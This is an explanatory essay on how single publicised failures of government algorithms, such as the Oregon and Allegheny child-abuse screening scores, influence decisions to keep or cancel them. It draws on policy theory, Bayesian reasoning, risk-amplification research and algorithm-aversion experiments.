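# How single visible failures affect decisions to deploy AI in government

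## The question and how it can be answered

Public bodies use algorithms to screen reports of child abuse, look for benefit fraud, predict crime and answer citizens' questions. Some agencies have dropped a system after one publicised failure, while others have kept theirs after several. Political scientists and psychologists have studied how much a single visible failure influences these decisions, compared with figures on the system's performance across all cases.

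In May 2022 Oregon's Department of Human Services told staff that its child abuse hotline would stop using a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of a bad outcome. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the announcement came weeks after the Associated Press published an investigation of a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Allegheny County kept its own score. Call screeners there began using it in August 2016, and the county's page on the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (AFST), describes their use of it in the present tense.

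It is hard to tell whether press coverage ended the system in Oregon, although the sequence of events gives that impression on a quick reading. The same difficulty affects most of the evidence on this subject.

### Terms

Public-sector AI means any algorithm, from a simple statistical score to a language model, that a public body uses to make, support or communicate decisions. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of them. A deployment decision is a public body's decision to adopt, expand, change, suspend or cancel such a system. Such decisions don't always follow a scandal. Oregon paused a pilot (a limited, temporary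 deployment meant to inform a decision on wider use) of an algorithm for deciding when foster children could return to their families. The department's spokesman gave inadequate data as the reason.

A salient incident is a failure, or small group of failures, that becomes widely known and involves identifiable people. Databases of AI failures use other criteria. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two of these databases. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. AIAAIC, a collection of AI incidents and controversies, requires that the event become public, but not that it have an identifiable victim.

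Aggregate performance data are measurements, such as error rates or effects on outcomes, taken across all of a system's cases or a fair sample of them. They mean little without a comparison. For example, some analyses in Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) used reports that staff must always investigate. The tool's score could not affect whether staff investigated those reports, so trends in them helped to estimate what would have happened without the score.

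Aggregate data can damage a system's reputation as well as defend it. The Associated Press investigation that preceded Oregon's announcement, *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), relied largely on rates that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had calculated. Between August 2016 and May 2018, Allegheny's algorithm flagged 32.5% of Black children reported as neglected for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8% of white children. The reporters could not identify first-hand any family flagged this way, because the county's family courts hold closed hearings and seal their records. So Allegheny received bad publicity without a salient incident in the strict sense, and Oregon's decision followed news about another agency's aggregate data.

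Political scientists draw a similar distinction. In his 1984 book on how issues reach a government's agenda, John Kingdon separated focusing events, such as crises and disasters, from two slower sources of information: indicators, which are statistics that track a problem, and feedback from evaluations of existing programmes. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes a stricter definition that Thomas Birkland proposed in 1997. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, it harms or threatens to harm a definable place or community, and policy makers learn of it at virtually the same time as the public. Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

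Failures of algorithms fit this definition only roughly. Allegheny County confirmed to the Associated Press that for more than two years a technical glitch had sometimes shown screeners the wrong scores. Only the news of this failure was sudden. DeLeo and colleagues see no sharp distinction between events and indicators, since statistics that accumulate quickly can push a problem onto the agenda much as a disaster does. A newspaper investigation that releases several years of error rates in one morning probably has the same effect.

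### Errors and base rates

A false positive is a case that a system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case that it misses. The base rate is how often an outcome or an error occurs across all cases. In child protection, screening a report in means sending it for investigation, and screening it out means closing it without an investigation.

In this invented example, a hotline receives 10,000 reports in a year, each about one child, and 500 of the children later come to serious harm, a base rate of 5%.

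| Who screens | Harmed children, screened in | Harmed children, screened out (false negatives) | Other children, screened in (false positives) | Other children, screened out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 350 | 150 | 2,400 | 7,100 |
| Staff with a risk score | 400 | 100 | 1,900 | 7,600 |

The score reduces both kinds of error. Staff who use it miss 20% of the children who come to harm, compared with 30% for staff alone, and they needlessly investigate 20% of the other children instead of about 25%. They still close 100 reports on children who then come to harm, and any of those 100 could become a salient incident. Nobody can identify the 50 extra children they catch, because that number is only the difference between two rows. Both ways of screening miss children every year, so a reporter could find a missed child under either one.

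The base rate also affects what share of flags are correct. With the score, staff screen in 2,300 children, of whom 400, or 17%, later come to harm. A critic could truthfully say that 83% of the investigations were needless, even though the system wrongly flags only 20% of the children who are in no danger, as a defender might point out. If the base rate were 20% and the two error rates stayed the same, half of all investigations would concern children who later came to harm. Real tables are harder to fill in than this one because nobody investigates the reports that staff close, and some harm is never discovered.

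Which errors the public hears about depends on the task. In child protection, a false negative can lead to a child's death that is widely reported, while a false positive stays in sealed files. In fraud detection, false positives are more visible because a wrongly accused person can go to a newspaper, whereas missed fraud has no victim who would complain. The publicly known failures are therefore a skewed sample of all failures, and the skew differs between agencies.

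### Four roles an incident can play

Suppose an agency cancels a system soon after a visible failure. The failure may have caused the decision, meaning the agency would otherwise have kept the system. It may have been a trigger that set the timing of a decision that was already likely. Officials may have used it to publicly justify a decision they made for other reasons. Or it may have been evidence of a wider defect.

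Whether an incident counts as a cause or a trigger depends on the period considered. DeLeo and colleagues recount how the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The spill looks like a cause over two years, but it may have been a trigger over twenty if Congress would eventually have passed a similar law. A claim that an incident caused a decision therefore needs a time limit, and Birkland looks for effects within two years of the event. In a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. If that holds for algorithms, incidents will mostly end systems that were already in trouble.

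Birkland also describes how participants in a debate give a large event whatever meaning best serves their goals, which is how an incident becomes a justification. An agency may want to drop a system because it costs too much or because staff ignore it, and then cite a public failure because that reason is easier to announce. The opposite also happens, since officials who gave way to bad press have some motive to deny it. Officials' stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of whether a public failure caused their decision.

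An incident can also be evidence of a wider defect. This role concerns whether officials were right to act, not what moved them. The defect is usually a shared error, which produces the same mistake in every similar case, so one known failure indicates many others. If someone had traced a single wrong score in Allegheny back to the glitch, that score would have been a good reason to check all the others. One of the 100 missed children in the table would not be a reason to check the rest, unless the case exposed a fault that the counts had hidden. An incident can cause a cancellation and also justify it on the merits, or it can cause one while adding nothing to what officials already knew, and the cancellation alone does not show which happened. DeLeo and colleagues make the same point about laws that follow disasters: a new law does not prove that anyone learned from the event, and many such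 laws only send more money to existing programmes.

### What would show that an incident drove a decision

An incident drove a decision if, without it, the public body would have decided differently within the period in question. Nobody can observe what the body would have decided, so any claim that an incident drove a decision has to rest on comparisons.

One approach is to compare systems that had a salient incident with similar systems that did not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agencies cancel 40 of every 100 systems within two years of an incident, and 30 of every 100 similar systems in any two years without one. If the two groups are otherwise alike, and an incident never saves a system from cancellation, then incidents account for about 10 of the 40 cancellations and the other 30 would have happened anyway. Someone who looked only at cancelled systems that had had an incident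 would find all 40, and might conclude that the incident caused every cancellation.

The two groups are rarely alike. Bad systems tend to produce more incidents and give officials more reasons to cancel, so part of the gap between 40 and 30 could reflect the quality of the systems. Journalists may also look hardest at agencies already in difficulty. The pools are also small. According to an American Civil Liberties Union count cited by the Associated Press, child welfare agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered algorithmic tools, but agencies in as few as 11 had deployed one.

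Knowing how similar incidents ended elsewhere also helps. If the same kind of failure ended one system but not another, the failure was not sufficient by itself. Oregon and Allegheny are such a pair, but they are badly matched because Allegheny had far more invested. It had commissioned its tool, paid for outside evaluations and advised other jurisdictions on building their own, while Oregon had borrowed the design. The number of earlier incidents also matters when matching cases. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tended not to open the way to policy change, whereas accumulated experience did, sometimes including that of neighbouring jurisdictions.

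Within one case, researchers use process tracing, the close examination of evidence about how a decision unfolded. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence by how much it can prove. An explanation must pass a "hoop" test to survive, but passing does not confirm it. For an incident to have led to a decision, officials must have known of the incident before they decided. Passing a "smoking-gun" test confirms an explanation, while failing only weakens it. The explanation would pass this test if minutes showed that an agency withdrew a planned renewal and gave the incident as its reason.

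In Oregon, the press coverage could have mattered, since the email to staff went out three weeks after the Associated Press investigation appeared, but there is no smoking gun. The manual for the replacement procedure, Evident Change's *SDM Screening and Response Priority Assessment Policy and Procedures* (2021), is dated November 2021, five months before the investigation. In Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use* (2022), the department's spokesman denied any connection with the investigation and said that the score could not be fitted into the new procedure. But he also told Ho and Burke that the state had decided only recently to replace the algorithm completely. The coverage cannot have started the change of procedure, though it may have hastened the end of the score. The press coverage and the new procedure can both be part of the explanation, because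 rival explanations do not always exclude one another, as Sherry Zaks showed in work that Collier takes up in a 2019 addendum.

No one kind of study can make all of these comparisons. Experiments come closest to showing what would have happened without an incident, because researchers decide at random who hears of a failure. But they measure only reactions, usually trust ratings or stated preferences, and the participants are not responsible for running a public service. Case histories cover real deployment decisions but seldom establish their causes, as the Oregon case illustrates. Evaluations provide aggregate performance data, which give some idea of what officials could have known and whether the failure in the news was typical. Counts of cancelled systems could provide the shares in the arithmetic above, but only if somebody also counts the systems that survived. Studies of pilots show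 whether officials act on measured results even when there is no scandal to distract them.

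## Theory: what one failure should count for, and why it may count for more

Anyone who says that officials overreacted to an incident needs some idea of how much the incident should have changed the officials' minds. Bayesian statistics, which expresses beliefs as probabilities and updates them with new data, gives a rough benchmark.

### What one more failure should change

Suppose a system fails in an unknown share of its cases, and each case has the same chance of failing regardless of the others. The calculation starts from a prior, a description of what someone believes about the failure rate before seeing the data. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution for this, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b. These work like imaginary past cases, a of them failures and b of them successes. After n real cases with k failures, the estimated failure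 rate (the posterior mean) is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

If a and b are both 1, the prior is uniform, meaning that every failure rate is equally likely at the start. After a pilot of 100 cases without a failure, the estimated failure rate is 1/102, or 0.98%. If the next case fails, the estimate rises to 2/103, or 1.94%. For an older system with 20 failures in 10,000 cases, the estimate is 21/10,002, or 0.210%, and one more failure raises it to 22/10,003, or 0.220%. The same event nearly doubles the estimate for the pilot but hardly changes it for the older system. Officials who cancelled the older system over its twenty-first failure would need a reason to accept a rate of 0.210% but not 0.220%.

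The choice of prior matters a good deal for the pilot and very little for the older system:

| Prior | Pilot, 0 failures in 100: before and after one more failure | Older system, 20 failures in 10,000: before and after one more failure |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.98%, 1.94% | 0.210%, 0.220% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.50%, 1.47% | 0.205%, 0.215% |
| a = 1, b = 999 | 0.09%, 0.18% | 0.191%, 0.200% |

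The top two rows use "noninformative" priors, which are meant to assume as little as possible, yet their results for a pilot with no failures differ by a factor of two. The bottom row would suit an agency that knows similar tools fail about once in 1,000 cases. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using such knowledge, because noninformative priors can give conflicting results when no failures have been observed.

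A simpler rule also shows how little a clean record proves. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of the "rule of three", which they credit to Hanley. If there are no failures in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. This is because the chance of n clean cases is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true failure rate, and that chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After 100 clean cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If the agency then used the system on 20,000 cases a year, that rate would mean 600 failures, so a failure soon after a clean pilot need not contradict the pilot.

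The upper bound is easy to misuse. If staff make a certain mistake in 2% of cases, an agency that compared that rate with the tool's 3% bound would reject a tool that had never made the mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule to compare options can end up mixing methods incoherently, and that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism.

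### Why large systems almost always have a failure to report

Suppose a system has 1 serious failure per 5,000 uses and an agency uses it 15,000 times. The expected number of serious failures is three, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^15,000, or about 95%. That chance would still be 78% with half the failure rate, and 26% with a tenth of it.

News that such a system has failed once is thus weak evidence about how good it is. Such news is only about 1.2 times as likely to come from the system with 1 failure per 5,000 uses as from the one with half that rate. The Beta calculation assumed that somebody checked the next case in line and found a failure. A reporter searches for failures, and a large system usually has one. An incident found this way should move the estimate even less than the hundredth of a percentage point in the example above. It would help more to know how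 many failures the reporter found and how many cases the search covered.

### When one failure deserves great weight

All of this assumes that cases fail independently. If one error affects many cases, they don't, and officials can learn more from a single failure than from thousands of uneventful cases. Suppose that before launch officials think there is a 5% chance that a system misreads a common type of payslip, which would make it get 10% of all cases wrong. Without that defect, they expect 1 failure per 1,000 cases, so their overall expected failure rate is about 0.6%. If the first case they check turns out wrong, the probability of the defect rises to 84% and the expected failure rate to 8.4%.

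A check of several thousand cases that found no errors would have ruled this defect out, provided the checkers could recognise it. If they worked from the same faulty rule as the system, they would have recorded every wrong decision as correct. Good aggregate figures are therefore weak evidence against a complaint that the rule itself is wrong, as it was in Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme. Officials can settle the matter, usually quickly, by running similar cases through the system to see whether the fault reappears.

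A failure that the developer had called impossible also deserves more weight than its effect on the failure rate alone would justify. A vendor might promise that a chatbot cannot show one citizen's file to another. A single leak refutes that promise, however many conversations went well before it. Leaks may still be very rare, but officials had relied on the vendor's understanding of the system and now know it was wrong in at least one respect. They therefore have reason to doubt the vendor's other assurances, especially about dangers that nobody has tested for.

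Thin evidence has a similar effect, as in the pilot. If the agency had agreed beforehand to stop at an estimated failure rate of 1.5%, one failure would have been enough to stop the pilot under the uniform prior. A long record can also become less informative when a supplier replaces the model behind a service, because the 10,000 cases that the old model handled may be weak evidence of how the new one will perform.

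Averages can also hide harm that falls on one group. Suppose that 200 of the older system's 10,000 cases concern people who applied in a minority language, and that 16 of its 20 failures are among them. Their failure rate is 8%, compared with about 0.04% for everyone else, although the overall rate of 0.2% looks excellent. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues note in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988) that critics have long faulted risk analysis for neglecting how harms are distributed between social groups. One publicised case may lead somebody to break down the figures by language for the first time. If the breakdown finds no difference, the case counts only as one failure among 10,000 cases.

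### How people judge a failure they hear about

Most people who hear about an incident have no count of cases to update. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut usually works, because common things are generally easier to recall. But other things also affect recall, and Tversky and Kahneman showed that this biases people's judgments of how often classes of words and repeated events occur.

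News coverage influences how people judge risks. People's estimates of the main causes of death are related to how much coverage each cause gets, according to research cited by Kasperson and colleagues. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, give the example of deer. Few Americans think of deer as dangerous, though they were involved in 500,000 car collisions in the United States in 1996, with 100 deaths. Industrial waste dumps get far more coverage and cause far more fear.

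If availability explains reactions to public-sector AI, people will overestimate a system's failure rate after a widely reported incident, and their estimates will fall as they forget it. Equally vivid coverage of a caseworker's mistake should raise their estimates of caseworkers' error rates just as much. It would count against this explanation if people gave roughly accurate estimates after an incident and still wanted the system withdrawn. Their objection would then have to be about something other than frequency, such as whether anyone is held accountable for the mistake.

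Another explanation is that people treat an accident as evidence of how well anyone understands the technology. The psychologist Paul Slovic discussed this "signal value" in a 1987 *Science* article. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, since trains are familiar and people believe they know why trains crash. *The Social Amplification of Risk*, which Slovic later wrote with Kasperson and other colleagues, contrasts this with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory, which can cause great concern if people take it to mean that nobody has the risk under control and that worse may follow.

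By this reasoning, a language model that gives one family false advice about benefits could cause more alarm than a misprinted leaflet that misleads thousands. The alarm should also weaken as that type of system becomes familiar. Evidence that alarm depends only on the number of people harmed, for new and old technologies alike, would count against the idea.

Reacting to signal value isn't necessarily a mistake. If little is known about a system, one failure should change people's minds a lot, as the pilot example shows. Problems arise when an agency has years of data on a system that the public is hearing about for the first time. A twenty-first failure in 10,000 cases should barely change the agency's estimate of the failure rate, but it may greatly change the estimate of people who know nothing about the earlier cases.

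Publishing the data may not close that gap. Kasperson and colleagues list events that may have high signal value, including a statement by regulators that a contaminant poses only a very low risk compared with other risks. People may conclude that those managing the risk do not care about those who will be harmed. An agency that answers a story about a wrongly accused claimant with its overall error rate could give the same impression.

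### How alarm spreads

Kasperson and colleagues built signal value into a wider framework, in which information about a risk passes through "stations" that include scientists, public agencies, the news media, activist groups and circles of friends. Each station filters the message and may strengthen or weaken it. They expect amplification to depend on how much information circulates, how far experts dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what symbols people attach to it. The general idea has some experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study in which Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass a message on a controversial topic along a chain, and the perceived risk grew along the way.

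In this framework, the effects can then spread well beyond the body responsible, like ripples in a pond. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers at first welcomed their rival's bad luck, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, regardless of who had made it. If press coverage of Allegheny's tool helped to end Oregon's, that was the same kind of effect. Psychologists use the term algorithmic transference for a version of this in individual judgment, where people generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalize from one person's failure to other people.

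The framework as a whole is hard to test because it also covers attenuation, in which the public largely ignores a serious risk such as indoor radon. Both a scandal after a minor failure and silence after a major one therefore fit it. Kasperson and colleagues called their proposal a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left later research to find out whether it could predict anything. Parts of it can be tested, however. Among incidents that do similar harm, those with more coverage and more public disagreement between experts should more often lead other agencies to drop their systems.

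They also reject the idea of a "true" risk that the public then distorts. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone, but it ruined the plant's owner financially and increased opposition to nuclear power. Conventional risk analysis would have left out those effects. An agency that counts only wrong decisions might similarly leave out what happens if citizens stop trusting it with their data. Even so, the response to an accident can create new dangers. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although these are by far the riskiest phases of operation. In the invented hotline example, an agency that dropped its score after a missed child would miss 50 more harmed children a year.

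Kuran and Sunstein are more willing to call a public reaction an error. They describe an availability cascade, a process in which a claim becomes more believable because more people repeat it. Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump. Suppose two residents say the place is dangerous. A third has doubts but agrees in public to avoid seeming stupid or callous. A fourth hears three alarmed neighbours, does not know that one is pretending, and becomes sincerely alarmed. As the cascade grows, doubters hear fewer people express doubt, and some stop doubting.

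A salient event usually starts the process, often with help from people who publicise selected incidents to advance a cause, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs. Many of them believe what they say, and their campaigns can do good by drawing attention to problems the public has long ignored. The same social pressure can also suppress concern about a real danger. If everyone in an agency praises a new system, a caseworker who has noticed strange results may keep quiet.

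For a public AI system, the theory implies that opposition will keep growing after an incident even when no new facts come out, and that people will sound more hostile in public than in an anonymous survey. Evidence that public and private opinions matched, and moved only when new facts appeared, would count against it. A mistaken cascade of beliefs can take hold only if most citizens have little reliable information of their own, so an agency that had made its error rates widely known before an incident should be better protected against one. If well-informed publics reacted just as strongly, the theory would be wrong about the cause. Kuran and Sunstein admit, however, that trivial events can decide whether a cascade starts and that nobody can always identify them afterwards, which makes it easy to explain away a failed prediction.

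They propose to insulate civil servants from sudden mass demands and to give the public an accessible database of scientific information about risks. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object to Sunstein's approach because they think disputes about risk are partly disputes between cultural visions of how society should be, and that expert cost-benefit analysis conceals this. If they are right, the same wrongful fraud accusation will divide people according to their values, and better statistics will not make them agree. If availability alone were at work, we would expect a similar shift in everyone who saw the news.

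### How governments respond

Before public alarm can lead to a system's cancellation, somebody has to put the matter on an agenda and somebody has to decide. Theories of focusing events deal with the first step. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why only some disasters change what governments discuss and do. A later overview, *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, describes how such events expose policy failures and mobilise groups to address them, which can create an opportunity for intensive discussion and possibly for change. It adds that the way these events work varies over time and across policy areas.

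Hearings, audits and legislative questions about an AI system should therefore jump soon after an incident, while cancellations should cluster where organised groups already had objections and an alternative to offer. A failure in child welfare, where civil liberties groups were already tracking algorithms, would be more likely to end a system than a similar failure in an obscure licensing office. It would count against the theory if official attention did not rise after incidents, or if cancellations were just as common where no group had taken up the issue. The theory explains less about cases where an agency quietly switches a system off before any legislator has heard of it.

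The theory of blame avoidance also covers those quiet decisions. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) trace the usual explanation to Kent Weaver's 1986 work, in which officeholders act to avoid the losses that blame can bring them. The argument assumes that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so a minister can expect trouble over one wrongly accused family and little thanks for thousands of correct decisions. The minister could then have reason to cancel a good system after an incident, even knowing that the failure was rare and that the public will be worse off.

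Blame avoidance and availability differ most clearly in what officials believe about a system's performance. Minutes would support blame avoidance if officials acknowledged that a system outperformed staff but dropped it because of the coverage, and availability if they greatly overestimated its error rate. If agencies cancelled failing systems equally often whether or not outsiders had heard of the failures, fear of blame would have little effect on cancellations.

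Blame avoidance can favour keeping an algorithm as well as cancelling it. An agency that drops a child-welfare score may be blamed for the next child whom staff miss, and its officials will weigh that risk against the risk of keeping the score. They can also try to shift blame to someone else. Hood, in *The Blame Game*, describes how officials avoid blame through presentation, or "spin", and through the way they structure organisations. A public body might buy its algorithm from a contractor, or insist that a caseworker formally makes every decision. Survey experiments discussed later test whether following an algorithm's advice itself shields officials from blame. Hood also sees some value in blame, since arguments over it can help to establish who was responsible.

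There is some evidence for the asymmetry among politicians. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise* reports research by Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan in which performance data made elected officials more willing to hold public managers responsible, but only when the data suggested poor performance. Managers who expect this have a reason not to collect or publish an algorithm's error rates. Without those rates, the public would have little besides incidents to judge the algorithm by.

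The evidence on deflecting blame supports the theory less well. *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) reports survey experiments in which elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. A governor who took responsibility for an algorithm's failure and kept the algorithm might therefore lose less support than the theory assumes. But politicians may misjudge what voters want and deflect blame anyway. *On credit and blame* argues that analysts often invoke these motives but do not understand them well.

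## Laboratory experiments on seeing an algorithm make a mistake

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs at least as well. *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, popularized the term and reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

### A statistical model against a person

In three of the experiments, participants played an admissions officer at a business school. They read eight facts about each of a series of real former applicants, such as degree, test score and interview quality. They then predicted the applicant's percentile among classmates on a measure of success that combined grades, respect from fellow students and early career outcomes. In the other two experiments, participants ranked US states from 1 to 50 by the number of airline passengers departing from them in 2011. Dietvorst and colleagues had built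 a statistical model for each task, using the same kinds of information that participants received.

The experiments had two stages. In the first, one group watched the model make forecasts and learned the true answer after each one. Another group made its own forecasts and learned the answers, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their pay in the second stage. The person was usually the participant, but in Study 4 it was someone who had taken part in Study 1. Studies 1 and 4 used the admissions task and paid $1 for each of ten forecasts within 5 percentiles of the truth. The airline task paid for a single forecast, with $1 for a perfect answer and 15 cents less for each rank of error. Study 2 showed everyone both sets of forecasts and varied only the payment rule.

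The model was the better bet in every condition, as people's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the admissions task and 90–97% larger in the airline task. In the control groups, more people bet on the model than on the person. In all four experiments that varied what participants saw, those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it, and across the experiments they chose the person most of the time. Watching the person forecast, and make larger mistakes, did not significantly reduce the share who bet on the person.

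The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in the share of people who bet on the model. It compares people who saw both forecasters with people who never saw the model. These are the largest drops consistent with the published test statistics and group sizes. If between 30% and 70% of the people compared bet on the model, the true drops are at most about a tenth smaller.

| Experiment | Task | Alternative to the model | Drop among all who saw both | Drop among those who saw the model win |
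|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Admissions | Own forecasts | 41 | 33 |
| Study 3a | Airlines | Own forecasts | 13 | 10 (not statistically significant) |
| Study 3b | Airlines | Own forecasts | 16 | 12 |
| Study 4 | Admissions | Another person's forecasts | 24 | 17 |

Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better. Even these people were less willing to bet on the model than people who had never seen it forecast, although in Study 3a this difference could have been due to chance. Study 3b repeated Study 3a with about two and a half times as many people and found a clearer effect. Dietvorst and colleagues ran it partly because similar studies they had run earlier had given weaker results.

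The drops are much smaller in the airline task, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. A large, visible advantage may therefore limit the drop, but the airline participants were also online workers rather than visitors to a university laboratory, and they bet on one forecast instead of ten.

### A reaction to a whole run of forecasts

Participants in these experiments saw the model make 10 or 15 forecasts in a row. In the admissions task, it missed the true percentile by about 23 points on average and came within 5 points less than a fifth of the time. This was closer to a small sample of aggregate performance data than to a salient incident. No participant saw a single dramatic failure after a long record of good results, although commentators often cite the experiments as evidence that one mistake is enough to make people abandon an algorithm.

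Some loss of confidence was justified, because watching the model brought people's estimates of its accuracy closer to the truth. In Study 1, the control group expected the model to come within 5 percentiles of the correct result 47% of the time, while people who had watched only the model expected 28%. The model's earnings imply that the true figure was about 18%.

Participants misjudged how the model compared with the human. Even so, those in Study 1 who saw both forecasters thought, on average, that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the true result more often than they would, 37% of the time against 32%. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the person bet on the person, especially if they had seen the model perform. Beliefs about accuracy therefore explain only part of the choice. If an agency corrected the public's beliefs about error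 rates, many people might still want the system removed.

Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants in every condition thought the model was more likely than the human to produce a perfect answer. That fits badly with one explanation they considered, that people choose a human because they hope for a perfect answer. Participants also thought that people were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and that the model was better at avoiding obvious mistakes. They might therefore expect a person to correct an error that they would see as permanent in a model.

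That belief can be reasonable, since a fixed formula does repeat its errors, but the supposed human advantage did not appear in these experiments. In Study 1, participants who had practised with feedback were off by an average of 26.7 percentiles in the first stage, and participants as a whole were off by 26.6 in the second.

### What people prefer before they see a mistake

The control groups' preference for the model suggests that people don't start out hostile to algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested this in *Algorithm appreciation* by giving people identical advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Half learned that the figure came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both labels were true, since the algorithm averaged earlier participants'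 guesses.

The measure was weight on advice:

(final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labelled as other people's. A weight of 0.45 means that someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would move 9 of the 20 pounds, to 152. People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked researchers in the field to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to favour human advice.

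The preference weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among national security experts, who relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did and lost accuracy as a result. If child-welfare supervisors are more like those experts than the lay participants, they may resist using a score even where the public doesn't object to it.

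Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers have misread Dietvorst's experiments as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Those experiments tested the effect of seeing an algorithm err, whereas the weight-guessing participants saw no errors before they decided how far to follow the advice. The two sets of results are compatible, since people may begin with a favourable view of an algorithm and lose it when they see it make mistakes.

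Later research has also found little sign of a general aversion. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked participants to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, and told them the answers came from either human economists or AI chatbots. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Antoniou's review of earlier work reports fairly consistent evidence of aversion in early studies and mixed or null results in later ones.

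The experiments can help explain public reactions to a failed government system. People may have disliked the system from the start and used the failure as an occasion to say so, or they may have trusted it, perhaps too much, and changed their minds when it failed. The experiments support the second explanation for ordinary forecasting tasks. They are less informative about decisions such as removing a child from a family, where people may object to an algorithm however well it performs.

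### Choosing once and choosing every day

Dietvorst's participants made one choice that covered all their paid forecasts. Many real users choose repeatedly and may behave differently. In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin analysed 221,000 insulin-dose decisions in which patients could rely on an algorithm or on their own judgment. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the increase in use after they made a mistake themselves. The opposite should have happened if people lost confidence in algorithms faster than in themselves, as Dietvorst and colleagues proposed.

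A laboratory experiment by Lin may explain why the results differ. Feedback led participants to favour the human when they made a one-shot decision, as in the 2015 experiments, but the algorithm when they decided repeatedly. One possible reason is that people who choose repeatedly can try the algorithm again after a bad result.

One advantage of the field data is that the decisions affected patients' own health. But nobody assigned the mistakes at random, and patients who distrusted the algorithm from the start may have contributed few decisions to the data. Patients also learn about their own errors quickly, because a wrong dose affects their blood sugar within hours. Call screeners who wrongly close a report may never hear what happened to the child. Without that feedback, their own mistakes could not make them more willing to use the algorithm.

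A caseworker who consults a score on every call is somewhat like the patients, while a director who decides whether to keep the score at all is closer to the participants who chose once. The same incident might therefore persuade a director to withdraw a system but have little effect on how staff use it. No experiment has tested that prediction in a public agency, but researchers could check it with usage logs from before and after an incident.

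### Which mistakes matter

In the experiments described so far, a mistake was a number some distance from the truth. Publicised failures are often mistakes so obvious that a reader wonders how anyone could make them. In *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman report four experiments on the effect of blatant mistakes, which they define as mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognise.

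In the first of four experiments, participants avoided an algorithm that made blatant mistakes, but less so if the researchers had boosted the participants' expertise. Two others compared blatant mistakes with equally wrong ones that were harder to spot, one using a predictive model in a numerical estimation task and the other a large language model in a reasoning task. Blatant mistakes did more damage in both. The fourth directly replicated an influential earlier study and found that blatant mistakes had contributed to the aversion observed there. Researchers may therefore have mistaken some reactions to obvious errors for reactions to algorithms.

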